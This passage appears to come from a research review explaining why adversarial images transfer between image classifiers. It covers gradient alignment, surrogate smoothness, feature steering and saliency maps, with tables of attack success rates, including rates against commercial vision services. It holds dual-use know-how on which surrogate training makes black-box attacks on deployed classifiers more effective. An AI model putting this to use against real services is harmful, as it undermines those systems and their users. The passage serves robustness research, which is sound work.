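Take an image with two pixel values, a budget of 0.5 and a surrogate gradient of (4, 3). The perturbation is (0.4, 0.3).

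| Victim's gradient | Size | Cosine with surrogate | Rise in victim's loss | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 0.96 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| (−3, 4) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

A victim can therefore resist a transferred image because its gradient is small or because it points in a different direction from the surrogate's. Most attacks on ImageNet instead limit the change to each pixel value, so every value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of the surrogate's gradient. The loss of the victim in the last row would then rise by 0.5 × (−3 + 4) = 0.5, because the two gradients have the same sign in the victim's larger entry.

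Demontis and colleagues confirmed their analysis on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with models ranging from linear classifiers to neural networks. In a network that distinguished eights from nines, stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) reduced both the average size of the input gradients and the error under attack.

The formula also helps explain why Djilani and colleagues found that models more robust to AutoAttack tend to be more robust to transferred images, since the size of the victim's gradient affects both kinds of robustness. It is consistent with the results of the early one-step defence too, which enlarged Inception-v3's gradients and left it vulnerable to transferred images.

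Adversarially trained victims resist some surrogates better than others. Their small gradients don't explain this difference, but the alignment between the surrogate's gradients and the victim's does. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared gradients on CIFAR-10. The average cosine between an undefended ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained VGG-16 was 0.131, and it rose to 0.178 when the ResNet-18 had light adversarial training. In another test, the VGG-16 victim was adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 0.05. Images from an undefended ResNet-18 fooled it 22.5% of the time, and images from a ResNet-18 with the same adversarial training fooled it 69.6% of the time. This was a weak defence, so the results are only limited evidence about well-defended victims.

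### Smoothness against alignment

The first-order formula treats gradients as constant, but they change as the attack alters the image. On an undefended surrogate they can change quickly, so an attack that starts in a gradient direction shared with the victim may soon turn away from it. Zhang and colleagues measure this change with the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. A smaller eigenvalue means a smoother model.

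Adversarial training lowers this curvature. If a photograph sits at a local minimum of the loss, the worst nearby loss is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is now the largest eigenvalue. Training on the left-hand side therefore penalises curvature, and the penalty grows with the square of the training budget. Photographs are not exactly at local minima, but in the experiments the eigenvalue did fall steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off. Meanwhile, alignment with undefended victims declined steadily.

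The two-pixel example shows how these trends can produce a peak. The victim's gradient stays at (3, 4) and the attack budget at 0.5, and the attack takes two equal steps.

| Surrogate | Gradient at first step | Gradient at second step | Cosine at the start | Rise in victim's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | (4, 3) | (4, −3) | 0.96 | 1.2 |
| Lightly trained | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 1.5 |
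| Heavily trained | (24, −7) | (24, −7) | 0.35 | 0.88 |

The surrogate without adversarial training starts in the direction best aligned with the target model, but its second attack step adds nothing. A lightly adversarially trained surrogate starts less well aligned but does better because its gradient direction stays the same between steps. Heavier adversarial training reduces alignment further without making the direction steadier, since the gradient is already constant after light training.

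If smoothness matters, other ways of making a surrogate smooth should also help. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 surrogates in several ways and ran PGD on each. The table gives untargeted success rates for perturbations of up to 8/255, averaged over three training runs.

| Training of the ResNet-50 surrogate | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 |
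|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Adversarial | 52.1% | 68.7% | 59.3% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 62.5% | 85.6% | 65.2% |
| Penalty on the logits' gradients | 68.5% | 87.0% | 67.6% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 58.7% | 72.8% | 42.3% |
| SAM with penalty on the logits' gradients | 76.6% | 93.6% | 73.1% |
| Strong label smoothing | 9.1% | 10.2% | 7.2% |

Both gradient penalties beat adversarial training on all three victims without using any adversarial images, although results for the loss-gradient penalty varied by up to 16 points between runs. This is good evidence for the smoothness explanation, but it does not rule out the feature-based one. A model with small input gradients has to rely less on fragile patterns, so the penalties may also remove non-robust features.

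Smoothness alone does not ensure good transfer. Label smoothing, which trains a model towards less than full confidence in the correct label, made the surrogates smoother but sharply reduced their alignment with the victims, and transfer fell. Zhang and colleagues think alignment suffers whenever training data differ from ordinary data. Three other augmentation methods, which mask parts of photographs or mix different ones, mostly lowered alignment too, which supports the hypothesis. Larger perturbations in adversarial training would also take the training images further from natural photographs, but these results do not show that adversarial training lowers alignment for the same reason.

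Across all the surrogates, smoothness and alignment together explained 69% to 92% of the variance in success rates, depending on the victim and the attack budget. At larger budgets, success generally correlated more strongly with smoothness and less strongly with alignment. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 as the victim, the correlation with smoothness rose from 0.54 at 4/255 to 0.75 at 16/255, while the correlation with alignment fell from 0.91 to 0.76. This makes sense because a larger budget allows a longer path, along which the surrogate's gradient can change direction more.

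The ranking of surrogates should therefore depend on the attack budget. Zhang and colleagues also sent ImageNette images to three commercial services, with these untargeted success rates:

| Surrogate's L2 training budget | Attack budget | Amazon | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undefended) | 8/255 | 9.4% | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8/255 | 9.6% | 38.2% | 35.0% |
| 5 | 8/255 | 7.8% | 22.2% | 15.6% |
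| 0 (undefended) | 16/255 | 13.4% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| 1 | 16/255 | 24.0% | 60.4% | 82.6% |
| 5 | 16/255 | 16.0% | 53.4% | 60.0% |

The surrogate with a training budget of 1 did best in every column. The one with a budget of 5 did worse than the undefended surrogate on all three services at 8/255, but at 16/255 it did better on two and about as well on the third, Baidu. A difference in attack budget alone can therefore produce a conflict like the one between Fenaux and colleagues' results at 4/255 and Awad and colleagues' results at 16/255.

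Training for smoothness may also help ViT surrogates. With PGD at 16/255, images from an ordinary ViT-B/16 fooled DenseNet-121 37.6% of the time, while images from one trained with SAM did so 69.9% of the time. However, the SAM model was also trained without strong augmentation or pre-training on a larger dataset, so SAM may not account for the whole increase.

Recent theory treats the same two requirements separately. Zheng and colleagues derived an upper limit on an image's expected failure on victims, which has roughly the form

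$$\text{failure on victims} \le \text{failure on surrogates} + \text{sharpness} + \text{discrepancy}.$$

Sharpness describes how quickly the attack's loss changes around the adversarial image, and discrepancy measures how differently surrogates and victims respond to such images. Earlier generalization theory assumes that the sample and the test cases come from the same population. A ResNet-50 surrogate and a ViT victim break that assumption, so Zheng and colleagues added the discrepancy term. The limit suggests choosing surrogates that resemble the victim, but an attacker cannot calculate the discrepancy for an unknown victim, and so cannot use the limit to predict which training budget will work best.

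### Steering the victim's internal features

Gradients describe how small changes to an image affect a model's loss. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* instead examines features, the outputs of the penultimate layer, from which the model computes its logits. An adversarial image could transfer because it changes many features that both models use, or because it changes a few that are easy to manipulate.

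Springer and colleagues took 10 target photographs and 990 starting photographs, all from different classes. For each of the 9,900 pairs, they perturbed the starting photograph $x_0$ so that the surrogate's features would match those of the target photograph $x_t$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/255} \big\|F_s(x_0+\delta) - F_s(x_t)\big\|_2.$$

They then gave both images to the victim and computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of features it produced. If the models use similar features, the victim's features should also move towards the target. The surrogates were ResNet-50s with different L2 training budgets, and all the victims were undefended.

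| Victim | Budget 0 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.577 | 0.673 | 0.655 | 0.636 | 0.539 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

Similarity peaked at training budgets of about 0.1 to 0.5 for most CNNs and 0.5 to 1 for most transformers, close to the budgets at which targeted attacks worked best. The table has no values for unperturbed pairs, so the changes within each row are more informative than the absolute values. For example, the 0.529 for CLIP does not show that an undefended ResNet-50 steers it well, because two unrelated photographs may already score that high under CLIP.

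Springer and colleagues conclude that undefended networks share few features, or only a few very vulnerable ones, while networks with light adversarial training share many features with every victim model tested. This limits the claim that undefended models learn similar non-robust features. These models may share enough features for an untargeted attack to transfer, but not enough for an attack to control a whole layer's activations in the victim.

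The experiment shows where in the victim transfer succeeds, but it is less convincing about why. The logits depend directly on the penultimate layer, so an image that steers this layer towards a target will usually steer the prediction too. Surrogates trained with large budgets are also harder to steer with a perturbation of 16/255, so ignoring features that undefended victims use may not be the only reason their transfer declines. The similarities measured in the victims do not separate these two effects.

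### Maps of the important pixels

Awad and colleagues instead used integrated gradients to map how much each pixel in a photograph contributes to a model's prediction. For a photograph of an ostrich, the map for an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 highlighted the head, body and legs, while the map for the undefended version highlighted feather texture and patches of background. They conclude that adversarial training makes models rely more on meaningful parts of objects, and that perturbations aimed at those parts transfer widely because many models use them.

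A few example maps are weak evidence for this. They don't show whether the pattern holds across the 2,000 photographs and 32 pairs of models in the transfer test, or whether pairs with similar maps have higher transfer rates. Zeng and colleagues came closer to testing this by measuring the overlap between the areas important to the surrogate and those important to the victim, before and after changing the attack.

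The maps are also hard to interpret. A highlighted body does not show whether the model responds to its shape or its feathers. Because the baseline is a black image, a completely black pixel gets a score of zero even if the model relies on it. Adversarial training tends to make gradients look more meaningful to people, so the maps could differ in this way even if the difference had nothing to do with transfer.

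At an attack budget of 4/255, adversarially trained surrogates did much worse against undefended victims. If meaningful features alone explained transfer, these surrogates would do better at any budget. A better test would perturb only the highlighted pixels, then only an equal number of other pixels, and compare how often the images transfer.

### Matching the explanations to the results

The trade-off between smoothness and alignment best explains why transfer peaks at light adversarial training, because it accounts for the rise, the fall and the influence of the attack budget. However, the most direct evidence comes from CNN victims and ten-class datasets. To explain why the best training budget is higher for transformer victims, researchers would need to measure how a ResNet-50's alignment with a ViT changes during adversarial training.

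Two of the explanations account for an adversarially trained victim's resistance to images made on undefended surrogates. They are compatible because a victim that gives little weight to fragile patterns has a small gradient in the directions that change them. The relabelled-dataset experiment shows that such patterns exist and help undefended models classify photographs. The gradient formula shows why changing them raises an adversarially trained victim's loss so little.

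Adversarial images probably transfer among adversarially trained models because these models share robust features. Adversarial training makes different models less sensitive to the same kinds of small change, which should make their gradients more alike. Zhang and colleagues found strong alignment among separately trained copies of one architecture when the training used adversarial images or penalised input gradients. But robust features are hard to change with small perturbations. This fits the results for adversarially trained surrogates, which gained only a few points at 4/255 but much more at 16/255, where the victims also had weaker defences. Repeating Springer and colleagues' feature-steering test on adversarially trained victims would show how many features these models share.
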